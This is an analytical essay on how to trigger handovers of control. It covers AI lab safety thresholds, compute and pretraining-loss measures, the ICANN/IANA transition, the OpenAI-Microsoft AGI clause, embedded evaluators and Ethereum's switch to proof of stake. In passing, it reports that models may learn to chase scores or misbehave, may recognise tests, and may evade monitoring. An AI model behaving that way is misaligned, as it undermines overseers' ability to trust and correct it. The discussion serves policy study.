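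Companies tend to rewrite thresholds and standards as their models approach them. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first had to meet it. It argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, so a few employees who might steal the model made little difference. That is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier for the company to meet. In February 2026 it replaced the whole policy, two weeks after conceding that it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached the junior researcher threshold. The new version omits that threshold. On 18 August, eleven days after its warning about Astra, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the rewrite to the models' progress as well as to the break-in.

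These dates don't prove bad faith, because people learn most about a threshold when a model is close to it, and some of the changes made the rules stricter or clearer. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a change was made to fix a rule or to avoid it. The simplest protection is to apply new wording only to models whose training starts after the change, so that the old wording still applies to the model that prompted it. None of the three policies appears to have such a rule.

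### Computing power as a substitute

Lawmakers have mostly avoided these problems by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company can estimate the number before training starts, and the model can't change it by behaving differently. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of pieces of text in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion weights that trains on 40 trillion pieces of text needs about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and with 5% more text it would need just over 10²⁶.

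California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced AI, uses that figure as its threshold, as does New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 counts later rounds of training toward the total as well as the first. A developer that has trained a model above the threshold must, among other things, publish a safety report whenever it releases another such model. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower figure, 10²⁵, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

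The higher figure, 10²⁶ operations, has become a poor guide to capability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the company's 2026 Claude models used fewer operations than that, including some that were the most capable available when they came out, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, this count includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that "most" still allows for the largest models having used more. If they did, SB 53 still covers Anthropic as a developer, but its duties for each new model would not apply to many of Anthropic's releases.

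The count also goes out of date as methods improve. Suppose that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. The law would no longer apply to it, though it would be just as dangerous. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, which would offset a little over two years of improvement at this rate. Kaplan thinks that a company could stay at the forefront in future without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, because much of its computing power goes into experiments and producing training data.

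A threshold set at a fixed number of operations is therefore likely to trigger later and later. It remains useful for exempting small developers, most of whom use far fewer operations. But even if it stayed up to date, it would be a bad trigger for a handover, because it measures the effort that went into building a system and provides no evidence that the system can do the job.

### Pretraining loss and Kaplan's alternative

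*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies agree on limits based partly on "pretraining loss". This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, which is what it learns to do in pretraining, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same thing in another form. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a quarter has a perplexity of 4. Under Pachocki's plan, each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

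Loss is a useful metric because it summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests. A company can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the riskier stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called loss a good candidate for one measure of an AI system's abilities.

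Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of results from many tests. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the numbers for OpenAI's models.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
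| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss also failed to track capability across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so nobody can compare their figures directly. To apply a common limit, they would first have to measure loss on the same text.

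Loss is also easy to game. According to Kaplan, a company could make it look worse at almost no cost, for example by adjusting the last part of pretraining in a way that later training would make up for. Customers wouldn't mind, because they never see the loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give a simpler example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A very capable model could manage without the letter "Z", but it would be bad at predicting ordinary text that contained one. They still think a limit on perplexity would do some good, and that it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

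Kaplan's third objection is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training tasks, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. He cited an automated audit of four recent Claude models that went through the later training together, in which the misconduct score fell steadily from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly accepts, because there are only four models and the largest was also the most likely to realise it was being tested. He also concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

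Kaplan proposes combining several measures rather than setting a single limit. Loss would remain as an early warning, alongside general ability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research while people are still involved. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has already proposed publishing AI's share of the research, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Kaplan would add outside evaluators working inside the companies and a waiting period before a company uses a new model for its own research.

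General ability is the most useful addition, because it covers both stages of training. Kaplan argues that it is also hard to game, since a company that wanted a lower score would have to sell a worse product or lie. This argument is less convincing for models a company uses only internally. In November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its index, against 179.4 for its best public one, and customers could not have noticed if the unreleased model's score had been understated. A company could also lower the score by testing with less effort. Kaplan's own comparison shows how much testing conditions can differ, because it used the best internal setup for Claude and the public one for OpenAI's models.

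The measures can also give conflicting results. METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than before, while general ability had not accelerated to the same degree. Anyone combining several measures into a trigger must decide in advance whether one of them is enough to activate it. One should be enough to add a safeguard that the company can later remove, but it is safer to require all of them for a permanent transfer of control.

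## Checking a list of conditions: ICANN from 1998 to 2016

The US government's handover of the internet's naming functions is probably the best-documented transfer of control based on a list of conditions. The government gave up its role in October 2016, sixteen years later than it had first planned, after deciding that ICANN and its community had met the conditions it published in 2014.

At the start, there was hardly a successor to take over. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had managed the internet's lists of names and numbers since he was a graduate student, under contracts with the Defense Department. People called this work the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), although no organisation of that name legally existed. The work came to consist of processing changes to the root zone file, giving out blocks of numerical addresses, and recording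 the technical codes that let computers interpret each other's messages.

### Why the government stayed

In January 1998 NTIA published a draft plan for a new non-profit to take over. The government would oversee the new body until it was stable, but "in no event later than September 30, 2000". The final version, NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), appeared in June and kept the date, but only "to the extent that the new corporation is established and operationally stable".

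That clause removed most of the date's force. The draft required the government to leave in 2000 even if it thought the new body was unready, but the final text let it stay until it was satisfied, with no measure of stability. Nobody could have enforced the date anyway, because the whole document was a policy statement without the force of law.

Caution was reasonable at first. ICANN had 14 staff in 2000 and revenue of about $6 million. Network Solutions had a government-granted monopoly on registering .com, .net and .org names. *Net privatization is caught in standoff* (Jackson 1999) reported that in mid-1999 the company was still arguing with ICANN and the Commerce Department about how to open the business to competition. In 2000 NTIA hired ICANN to perform the IANA functions, under a contract that cost the government nothing, and it signed new contracts in 2001, 2003 and 2006. *Internet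 Management* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described limited progress on the wider project and an uncertain outcome.

Unreadiness explains less of what happened later. In 2005 NTIA announced that the United States would continue to authorise changes to the root zone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Domain Names*, which suggests that the government planned to keep that role. In 2009 a separate agreement meant to make ICANN more open and accountable was about to expire, and opinion on its progress divided largely along national lines. Many American companies and public-interest groups said that ICANN was still not accountable enough and needed the US government's backing to keep other governments out. Many organisations abroad said that ICANN had done what was required. Both sides could hold their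 positions indefinitely because they had no agreed test of accountability.

As a compromise, the government signed a new agreement with no end date, in which ICANN accepted regular reviews by its community. The government kept the IANA contract and the veto that came with it.

Delay was also easy. The contract was free, ICANN did the work either way, and few users knew or cared who approved changes to the root zone. The people who objected most to American control could not end it.

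### The conditions of March 2014

By 2013 keeping its oversight role had become politically harder for the United States. Edward Snowden had disclosed the extent of American surveillance, and even opponents of a handover thought the disclosures could win support for governments that wanted more control over the naming system. In October the internet's main technical organisations publicly called for faster "globalization" of ICANN and the IANA functions.

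On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would let its contract lapse if the internet's users and operators produced an acceptable plan, and it asked ICANN to organise the work. The plan needed broad community support, and it had to satisfy four principles:

- support and enhance the "multistakeholder model", in which companies, engineers, governments and civil society groups all take part in decisions
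- maintain the security, stability and resilience of the domain name system
- meet the needs and expectations of the customers and partners of the IANA services
- maintain the openness of the internet

NTIA also said that it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government-led or intergovernmental organisation.

It explained some of these phrases. Stability, for example, meant avoiding any single point where the system could fail or someone could capture it, and meeting customers' needs meant clear service levels and audits. But no condition came with a number or a test.

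The ban on a government-led replacement was the clearest item, because a United Nations agency is easy to recognise. But the people coordinating the plan at first left it off their form for checking proposals, which listed only the four principles. In January 2015 Milton Mueller, then at Syracuse University, suggested adding the ban as a fifth criterion. Drazek (2015) seconded him on the group's mailing list, and the group's final assessment covered the ban.

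### One plan for operations, another for accountability

NTIA asked who would run the IANA functions and who would hold ICANN to its own rules after government oversight ended. It treated these questions as linked and said both needed answers before any transfer.

The ICG, a coordination group of 30 people from 13 communities, handled operations. In September 2014 it asked the main users of each IANA function to write a plan for it by January 2015. The groups responsible for numerical addresses and technical codes finished on time. Outside bodies already set the policy for those functions and used ICANN as a contractor, so the groups proposed few changes.

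The group responsible for names missed the deadline. ICANN managed names itself under NTIA's contract, so removing NTIA would leave nobody supervising it. The group chose a compromise between creating a new outside supervisor and trusting ICANN to supervise itself. ICANN would move the existing staff into a new subsidiary, Post-Transition IANA (PTI). A committee of customers would monitor PTI's performance, and if PTI failed badly and nothing else worked, the community could give the work to another operator.

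NTIA's veto over individual changes to the root zone ended without passing to anyone else. The group had proposed abolishing it because they thought it added little to security. NTIA's power to approve changes to the design of the root zone system went to ICANN's board, which would act on the advice of a technical committee.

Since ICANN would now supervise its own subsidiary, the names group made its plan conditional on the plan for accountability reforms. ICG's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal* described the names plan as complete only if those reforms went through as specified. ICANN therefore could not accept the extra power without the new limits on it.

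A separate working group wrote those limits. ICANN's constituent organisations appointed its 28 members, and another 172 people took part. The group proposed an "Empowered Community", a legal body through which five of those organisations could reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its bylaws, remove its directors and, as a last resort, go to court in California. Three or four of the five, depending on the power, would have to support using it, and no more than one could object.

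### Which reforms had to come first

The accountability group sorted its reforms into two batches. ICANN had to put the Work Stream 1 reforms in place, or commit to them, before the handover, while those in Work Stream 2 could wait until afterwards.

The division makes sense because the community would have less bargaining power after the handover. Until then, ICANN's board needed the community's support, because NTIA would not accept a plan without it. Afterwards the board would already have what it wanted. Any reform the board might resist therefore belonged in Work Stream 1, even if it was difficult, while reforms that only needed a lot of study could come later.

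Suppose ten reforms remain, each takes two months, and the handover is a year away. Finishing all ten first would delay the handover by eight months. If the successor's leaders would willingly adopt seven of them at any time, only the other three have to come first, and those take six months. But it is hard to predict which three the leaders will lose interest in once they are in charge.

ICANN's community put the Empowered Community in Work Stream 1. This was probably its most important choice, because a community that can remove the board has some means of insisting on everything else. The treatment of human rights was less satisfactory, because Work Stream 1 added a commitment to respect them to the bylaws but left Work Stream 2 to work out what the commitment meant. Work Stream 2 also took on the question of jurisdiction, which mattered a good deal outside the United States. The Centre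 for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, wrote that India had an interest in an agreement that "internationalizes" the operator of the IANA functions, but the plan left ICANN in California.

The work took longer than NTIA had hoped, so in August 2015 the agency extended the contract by a year. ICANN's board approved both plans on 10 March 2016 and sent them to NTIA the same day.

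### How NTIA judged the plan

NTIA said on 11 March that it hoped to finish its review within 90 days, and it announced its decision on the ninetieth day. With other agencies, including the Defense and Justice Departments, it had broken the broad conditions into detailed questions, such as whether the plan had adequate protections against capture. It applied these questions to each of the plan's four parts (names, numbers, technical codes and accountability) and marked each answer as met, partly met or not met. NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) concluded that every part satisfied every condition.

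| Condition | Main evidence NTIA relied on | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Broad community support | Over 26,000 hours of work, 33,000 emails and 600 meetings and calls; approval by the organisations involved | What people who took no part thought |
| Multistakeholder model | Existing bodies keep their roles, and the community can overrule the board | Whether the community could agree to use its powers |
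| Security and stability | Almost no change to daily operations | How the system would cope with a crisis without NTIA |
| Customers' needs | The customers wrote the plans and were happy with ICANN's work | Whether they would stay happy |
| Openness | Bylaws commit ICANN to neutral administration | Whether ICANN would resist pressure to do otherwise |
| No government-led replacement | Governments remain advisers and cannot use the community's powers alone | How much influence short of control is acceptable |

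The evidence on stability was the most convincing, since most of the same people would continue doing the same work. Alissa Cooper, who chaired the ICG, told Congress that continuity was the plan's key strength. The one technical change was that NTIA would no longer approve updates to the root zone. ICANN and Verisign tested this properly, running a parallel version of the system without NTIA for 90 days. NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority Functions* (2016) records that ICANN submitted its final report on the trial on 22 August, more than two months after NTIA had declared the conditions met.

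Nobody could test the accountability reforms in the same way, so the working group ran "stress tests" on paper. It listed 37 things that might go wrong, including bankruptcy, a lawsuit and a takeover by one interest group, and asked whether the old and new rules could deal with each.

One of the questions was whether a group inside ICANN could gain influence by changing its own procedures. Governments advised ICANN through a committee that worked by consensus, and ICANN's board had to give the committee's advice special consideration. If the committee switched to majority voting, a bloc of governments could have claimed the same treatment for advice that other governments opposed. The plan closed this loophole by reserving special treatment for advice to which no member government formally objects. This is a good example of preventing a participant from exploiting a rule by redefining one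 of its terms. The group working on the plan found the loophole by going through the rules and asking how each participant might abuse them.

### What the GAO asked NTIA to add

In August 2015, 17 months after NTIA published its conditions, GAO's *Internet Management* (2015) found that NTIA had not yet decided how it would judge whether a plan met them. GAO recommended that NTIA draw on an established evaluation method, such as the COSO framework, a set of principles that organisations use to check their internal controls.

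NTIA agreed. It drew up further questions based on three parts of the framework, which covered the organisation's general environment, its handling of risk and its monitoring. These questions revealed some gaps, mostly at PTI, which did not yet exist. NTIA's *COSO Assessment Chart* noted, for instance, that nobody had written standards of conduct for PTI's board. The accountability plan let the community demand an audit of ICANN if it suspected fraud, but did not settle who would oversee the audit. NTIA recommended that ICANN and its community address such gaps, but did not make this a precondition for the handover.

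Those gaps were fairly small, and NTIA could reasonably leave them for later. But if an evaluation cannot delay the handover, it is only advisory. The GAO later marked its recommendation as implemented because NTIA had used a framework and documented the results. That confirms NTIA followed a sensible procedure but doesn't establish that it reached the right answer.

NTIA also asked a panel of corporate governance experts whether a government or company could capture ICANN under the new rules. The panel considered the prospect "extremely remote".

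Choosing the questions so late prevented the people writing the plans from tailoring them to the checklist. But two of the three operational plans had been finished for months when the GAO reported, so NTIA could have chosen questions it already knew the plans would pass. There is no sign that it did so deliberately. Publishing the questions along with the conditions would have removed the doubt.

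### How the list could have gone wrong

It is hard to say what would have led NTIA to decide that the plan failed on openness or the multistakeholder model. Some of the evidence was also circular. NTIA's main reason for concluding that the plans met customers' needs was that customers had written them, and both working groups had already assessed their own proposals and judged that they passed.

The condition of "broad community support" was vague about what counted as support. According to the NTIA chart for the accountability plan, each of the organisations behind the working group supported sending the proposal forward, including the governments' advisory committee. But in a question reproduced in Cooper's *Answers to Questions for the Record*, Congressman Greg Walden noted that this committee had neither approved the transition proposal nor objected to it. These statements can both be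 true if declining to object counts as support, but the condition did not say whether it did.

The figures for hours and emails measure effort, and a few determined people can produce a lot of it. At 2,000 hours a year for a full-time employee, 26,000 hours is the work of six or seven people over two years, on behalf of a network with billions of users. The accountability group alone held 221 calls or meetings in two years, about two a week. Someone whose employer pays for that time can keep up much more easily than a volunteer, so companies and professional lobbyists had an advantage even though anybody could join.

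The working group did have one good defence against packing. Only the appointed members took part in formal decisions, so an interest group could not win by signing up fifty participants, though it could still wear down the others by raising the same point at every meeting. Opponents could also put their disagreement on record. The group had more than 200 regular participants, but the final accountability report included only five minority statements, none of which rejected the handover itself. The small number of statements is better evidence of support than the number of emails, though it is little guide to the views of people who never joined.

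The ban on a government-led replacement had a different weakness, because it ruled out government control but did not limit government influence. Under the plan, governments gained a vote as one of the five members of the Empowered Community, except on matters concerning their own advice. ICANN's board would also need 60% of its votes to reject governments' consensus advice, which meant ten of its 16 voting directors instead of the nine needed for a simple majority. NTIA maintained that nothing in the accountability plan increased the role of governments. That is hard to accept, although the increase was small and fell far short of control.

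A list of conditions can also be too strict. Suppose it has six items, and a fallible certifier judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. A successor that meets all six conditions passes the whole list only 53% of the time, so many justified handovers will be late. A successor that fails one condition passes about 6% of the time. If the certifier instead recognises every condition that has been met, but also passes half of those that haven't, every successor that meets all six passes, and so do half of those that fail one. The list is the same in both cases but the results differ, so adding conditions won't necessarily make a handover safer. In 2016 NTIA behaved more like the second certifier, treating unfinished details as work for later.

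### The opposition in Congress

Members of Congress began trying to stop or slow the handover within two weeks of the announcement. The contract would end by itself if NTIA did nothing, so they had to pass a law to intervene.

They came closest with the budget. From December 2014 Congress barred NTIA from spending money to give up its role. Congress renewed the ban for the 2016 financial year but specified that it would not apply in 2017. The 2016 financial year and the contract both ended on 30 September 2016. A House committee voted in May 2016 to continue the ban for another year, but this did not become law in time.

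Another bill, the DOTCOM Act, passed the House by 378 votes to 25 in June 2015. It would have required NTIA to certify that the plan met its conditions and that ICANN had adopted the necessary bylaws, and then to wait 30 legislative days before handing over control. The proposal was moderate, and the size of the vote suggests that many supporters of the handover found it acceptable. The Senate's version went to a committee and never became law. In June 2016 Senator Ted Cruz introduced a stricter bill, which would have barred the handover without a new act of Congress.

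The Congressional Research Service set out the arguments on both sides. Opponents wanted to keep NTIA's unused veto as a safeguard for emergencies. NTIA replied that its work was clerical, which was true of its daily tasks but didn't address emergencies. The better reply was that the Empowered Community would take over as the check on ICANN's board, but in 2016 this was only a prediction, because that body had never acted.

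Opponents also feared that repressive governments would gain influence. Supporters thought American control was itself the problem, because the United States could hardly argue against government control of the internet while holding a special position of its own. If it broke its promise to leave, countries that wanted to move the system to the United Nations would have a stronger case. Both effects are plausible, and nobody had a good way to measure either.

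A narrower dispute concerned .gov and .mil, the domain endings that American public bodies and armed forces use. No contract guaranteed the government's control of them. In June 2016 ICANN agreed by letter not to reassign them without NTIA's written approval. Critics wanted a binding contract, and it's hard to see a good reason for refusing one, since it would have placed little burden on ICANN and removed an objection that any voter could understand.

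The most persuasive opponents asked only for a delay. They pointed out that the handover was irreversible, that the new structures were untested and that Work Stream 2 was unfinished. Supporters answered that the community had reached agreement after two years of work and that another postponement would make the American promise look insincere, which was a real risk after sixteen years.

### The property argument and the lawsuit

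Some opponents argued that NTIA would be giving away government property, which only Congress can authorise under the US Constitution. Four senior members of Congress asked the GAO for a legal opinion. GAO's *Department of Commerce* (2016) came out on 12 September, less than three weeks before the contract ended. It found that the root zone file was probably not government property, since its contents are public and nobody seems to have an exclusive right to it. The government did own a right to have ICANN and Verisign carry out their agreements. NTIA would dispose of this right if it cancelled the agreements early, which it had the authority to do, but not if it let a contract expire.

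The GAO warned that its opinion was limited because important contract documents from the 1970s to the 1990s were missing. It took no view on whether the handover was wise, but said Congress might wish to act if it wanted direct American oversight to continue.

The attorneys general of Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas took the property argument to a federal court in Texas anyway. They sued late on Wednesday 28 September, according to the Arizona Daily Star, two days before the contract was due to end. Michael Froomkin, a law professor quoted in CircleID (2016), called the claim meritless because the government was only giving up a contractual right to veto changes to a file on a privately owned machine. A group of internet companies and technical organisations, including the Internet Society, filed a brief supporting the government. They complained that the states had taken no part in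 the two-year process and were now asking the court to act in haste.

Judge George Hanks refused to stop the handover on 30 September. In his written order, quoted in Murphy's *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed* (2016), he found that the states were unlikely to win and had not shown a substantial threat of irreparable injury. The contract expired that night, and the states dropped the case two weeks later, according to Domain Mondo's *IANA Transition* (2016).

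The government's lawyers had dismissed the complaint as "full of 'coulds' and 'mays'". That was a fair legal argument, but nearly every warning about a premature handover describes what could happen. A court that requires proof of a specific harm will rarely stop a handover in advance, so people who want protection against a premature one need to write it into the conditions.

### What the expiry date did

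In 2015 NTIA extended the contract because the conditions had not been met, but in 2016 it kept to the end date. It could have extended the contract again, but the spending ban was ending and the community expected to finish. A presidential election was due in November, so a long extension would have left the decision to the next administration.

A firm date probably helped the working groups to compromise, but it also encouraged everyone to count nearly finished work as finished. On 12 August ICANN told NTIA that it had completed the required tasks or would do so in time. Four days later NTIA replied that it intended to let the contract expire "barring any significant impediment". On 30 September, the contract's final day, ICANN confirmed that the last tasks were complete. If one of them had gone wrong that afternoon, NTIA would have had only a few hours to arrange an extension, after saying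 for months that it wouldn't need one.

ICANN had approved its new bylaws in May, but they took effect only when the contract expired. The community gained the power to overrule the board just as the government lost its ability to step in, so nobody could test the two together. Postponing the handover, as opponents wanted, would not have changed this, because it would have postponed the bylaws too. NTIA could instead have asked ICANN to put the bylaws into force in 2016 and let the contract run for another year. The community could then have tried out its powers, perhaps in a budget dispute, while mistakes were still easy to fix. But this would also have meant another year of American control and given Congress another chance to prevent the handover.

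## Deciding who declares that the trigger has been met

NTIA, which wanted the internet handover to succeed, wrote the conditions for it and then declared that ICANN's community had met them. Most promises leave this decision to an interested party, because one is already available and usually knows the most. Anthropic's board, for example, decides whether the fundraising milestones in the company's trust have been met. The alternatives are an outside panel, a court or public agency, and software that acts automatically on a number.

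A certifier that gains when the trigger is met will be tempted to declare it too early. One that loses can stay silent, and outsiders will struggle to prove that it should have declared the trigger met. OpenAI has made one promise under which it would gain from the declaration and another under which it would lose.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing power and agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. The licence would not cover anything that counted as AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from the 2019 announcement to the clause's end.

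| Terms | What OpenAI could do | What Microsoft could do |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Declare AGI by a decision of its own board and keep the new technology out of the licence | Sell products based on whatever OpenAI had built before AGI |
| 2023 | Claim AGI once its systems could earn about $100 billion in profit | Keep its rights until then |
| October 2025 | Declare AGI and, if a panel agreed, end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research methods | Use models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and pursue AGI without OpenAI |
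| April 2026 | Sell through any cloud company, and stop sharing revenue after 2030 or once payments reach a cap | Use models and products through 2032 without exclusivity, and stop sharing its own revenue with OpenAI |

In 2019, the only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Reasonable people could disagree for years about whether a system fits that description, and OpenAI's board would make the final decision. The board had a strong interest in the outcome, since declaring AGI would cut off the company's largest investor. Microsoft's main protection was probably OpenAI's dependence on its money and data centres.

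The second version replaced the judgement with a number. In December 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The figure makes sense as a commercial term, because it delayed the loss of Microsoft's rights until the technology could earn enough to pay the investors in full. But it is a poor measure of intelligence, because a very able system might earn little if rivals sold similar ones cheaply, and a popular product with narrow abilities might earn a great deal.

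The profit figure was also less objective than it looked, because the test was the *ability* to generate the profit. Somebody had to forecast future earnings, and OpenAI could have written an optimistic forecast. Wired reported in 2025 that Microsoft had to agree before OpenAI could claim to have met the test. If so, Microsoft, which would lose rights once the test was met, could refuse to agree, and the likely result was a lawsuit.

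OpenAI (2025) announced the third version on 28 October 2025. An independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI, and fewer of Microsoft's rights would depend on one. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to research (the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its systems) would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. A declaration could also benefit Microsoft by lifting a limit on the computing power used for any AGI it tried to build with OpenAI's technology.

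The panel could only check a declaration that OpenAI had already made, and Microsoft could not ask it to decide whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI therefore still chose when to declare AGI, and it stood to gain financially. The revenue share was 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI $2 billion on every $10 billion of later sales. The announcement included no definition of AGI and no details of who would appoint the experts, what evidence they would see or how long they would have. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition was unchanged, but they still did not publish it.

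A panel's reliability also depends on how many of the claims it reviews are false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AGI has arrived in a given year, and that OpenAI would certainly declare it if it had. Because a declaration saves OpenAI money, suppose there is also a 50% chance that it would declare AGI if it hadn't arrived. In 100 such years there would be 10 correct declarations and 45 wrong ones. A panel that accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones would approve nine of each, so half of its approvals would be wrong. If penalties reduced OpenAI's chance of making a false declaration from 50% to 5%, about 91% of the same panel's approvals would be correct. A clause that creates a panel should therefore also penalize the declaring party for a failed claim, perhaps by barring it from making another for two years.

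Nobody had tested this panel before fixed terms replaced the clause in April 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, agrees with Willison that the AGI condition is gone. The pressure for change seems to have been commercial. Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute a deal that included a planned $50 billion Amazon investment in OpenAI, and Microsoft's exclusive rights hindered sales through other cloud companies. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) reports at least three revisions of the contract since the start of 2025.

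Dates were a good solution here because both sides mostly wanted to know what they owned. The companies could also renegotiate a bad trigger whenever it became a nuisance to both. A founder who promises control to thousands of future users has no counterparty to renegotiate with, and so has to choose the right certifier in the first draft.

### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The commitment was meant to prevent a race in which nobody has time for safety. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

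Willison wrote in April 2026 that the charter had not changed since at least March 2019, so it still contained the promise. OpenAI appears never to have acted on the promise.

OpenAI might never declare that the trigger in its charter has been met, because doing so would oblige it to abandon its own business plan. The company itself decides whether a rival is close to building AGI, shares the right values and takes safety seriously. The charter names nobody who could insist on a decision, and it doesn't require OpenAI to consider the question at any particular time.

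The test of a better-than-even chance is less precise than it looks, because two honest forecasters could put the same rival at 40% and 60%, and later events would not prove either wrong. The test can also fail in a crowded race. If four rivals each have an independent 20% chance of building AGI within two years, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 59%. No single rival meets the test, even though the race the promise was meant to prevent is well under way.

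OpenAI could make the promise much stronger without changing its aim. It could name several outside forecasters with good records, have them publish an estimate for each leading company every six months, and commit to open talks with any company whose median estimate exceeded 50%. Judging a rival's values would remain difficult, but OpenAI would have to explain in public why a rival that had passed the numerical test had failed the others.

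### Evaluators inside the company

The company holds most of the evidence an outside certifier needs. In late 2026, the two leading American AI companies began letting outsiders see more of it.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

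Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but bank examiners work for the government and the bank cannot dismiss them, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient, even if nobody threatens it.

The right to publish is valuable because a company will be more careful about its claims if it knows METR may contradict them. Redactions limit this benefit. Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence in METR's October report that readers had to trust METR's judgement, though that is still better than having to trust Anthropic's. OpenAI's agreed scopes have a different weakness, which is that nobody may be responsible for looking for a danger that falls between two of them.

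These evaluators can report that a model seems to have crossed a threshold, but the companies still decide whether it has. A handover clause could usefully build on this arrangement by making the evaluator's published finding trigger the handover unless a second body overruled it within, say, 30 days.

Public authorities are starting to push for independent oversight. A White House body called the SI Force has given the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff had already called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas and argued that the law should require them everywhere (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

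### Letting software decide

Software has no career or business to protect, and it acts as soon as a measurement reaches the threshold. But it can only act on what it can detect, and someone has to choose the threshold.

Ethereum's developers faced that choice when they moved the network from miners to validators in 2022. Ethereum had used block numbers to trigger earlier upgrades, but EIP-3675, the technical proposal for the switch, rejected this method because an attacker with a small share of the mining power could have exploited it.

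While miners ran Ethereum, computers on the network followed whichever chain of blocks contained the most work. Work was measured by each block's "difficulty", which reflects how many guesses a miner needs on average to produce it. Suppose an attacker with 10% of the mining power builds a separate chain in private. Difficulty adjusts to the power available, so the attacker's blocks eventually arrive as often as those on the main chain, though each contains only a ninth as much work. The attacker's chain therefore reaches the block number chosen for the switch at about the same time as the main chain. Before the switch, it is harmless because the computers ignore the chain with less work. After the switch, validators' votes, rather than work, decide which chain counts. If the first validator to propose a block built it on the attacker's chain, the network could end up following a false history.

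EIP-3675 tied Ethereum's switch to proof of stake to the total difficulty of all the blocks in a chain, which measures the computing work behind them. The developers set the threshold at 58,750,000,000,000,000,000,000. An attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power would need nine times as long as everyone else to do the remaining work, so the main chain would reach the threshold first. Every computer on the network could check the total for itself, so nobody had to order the switch on the day.

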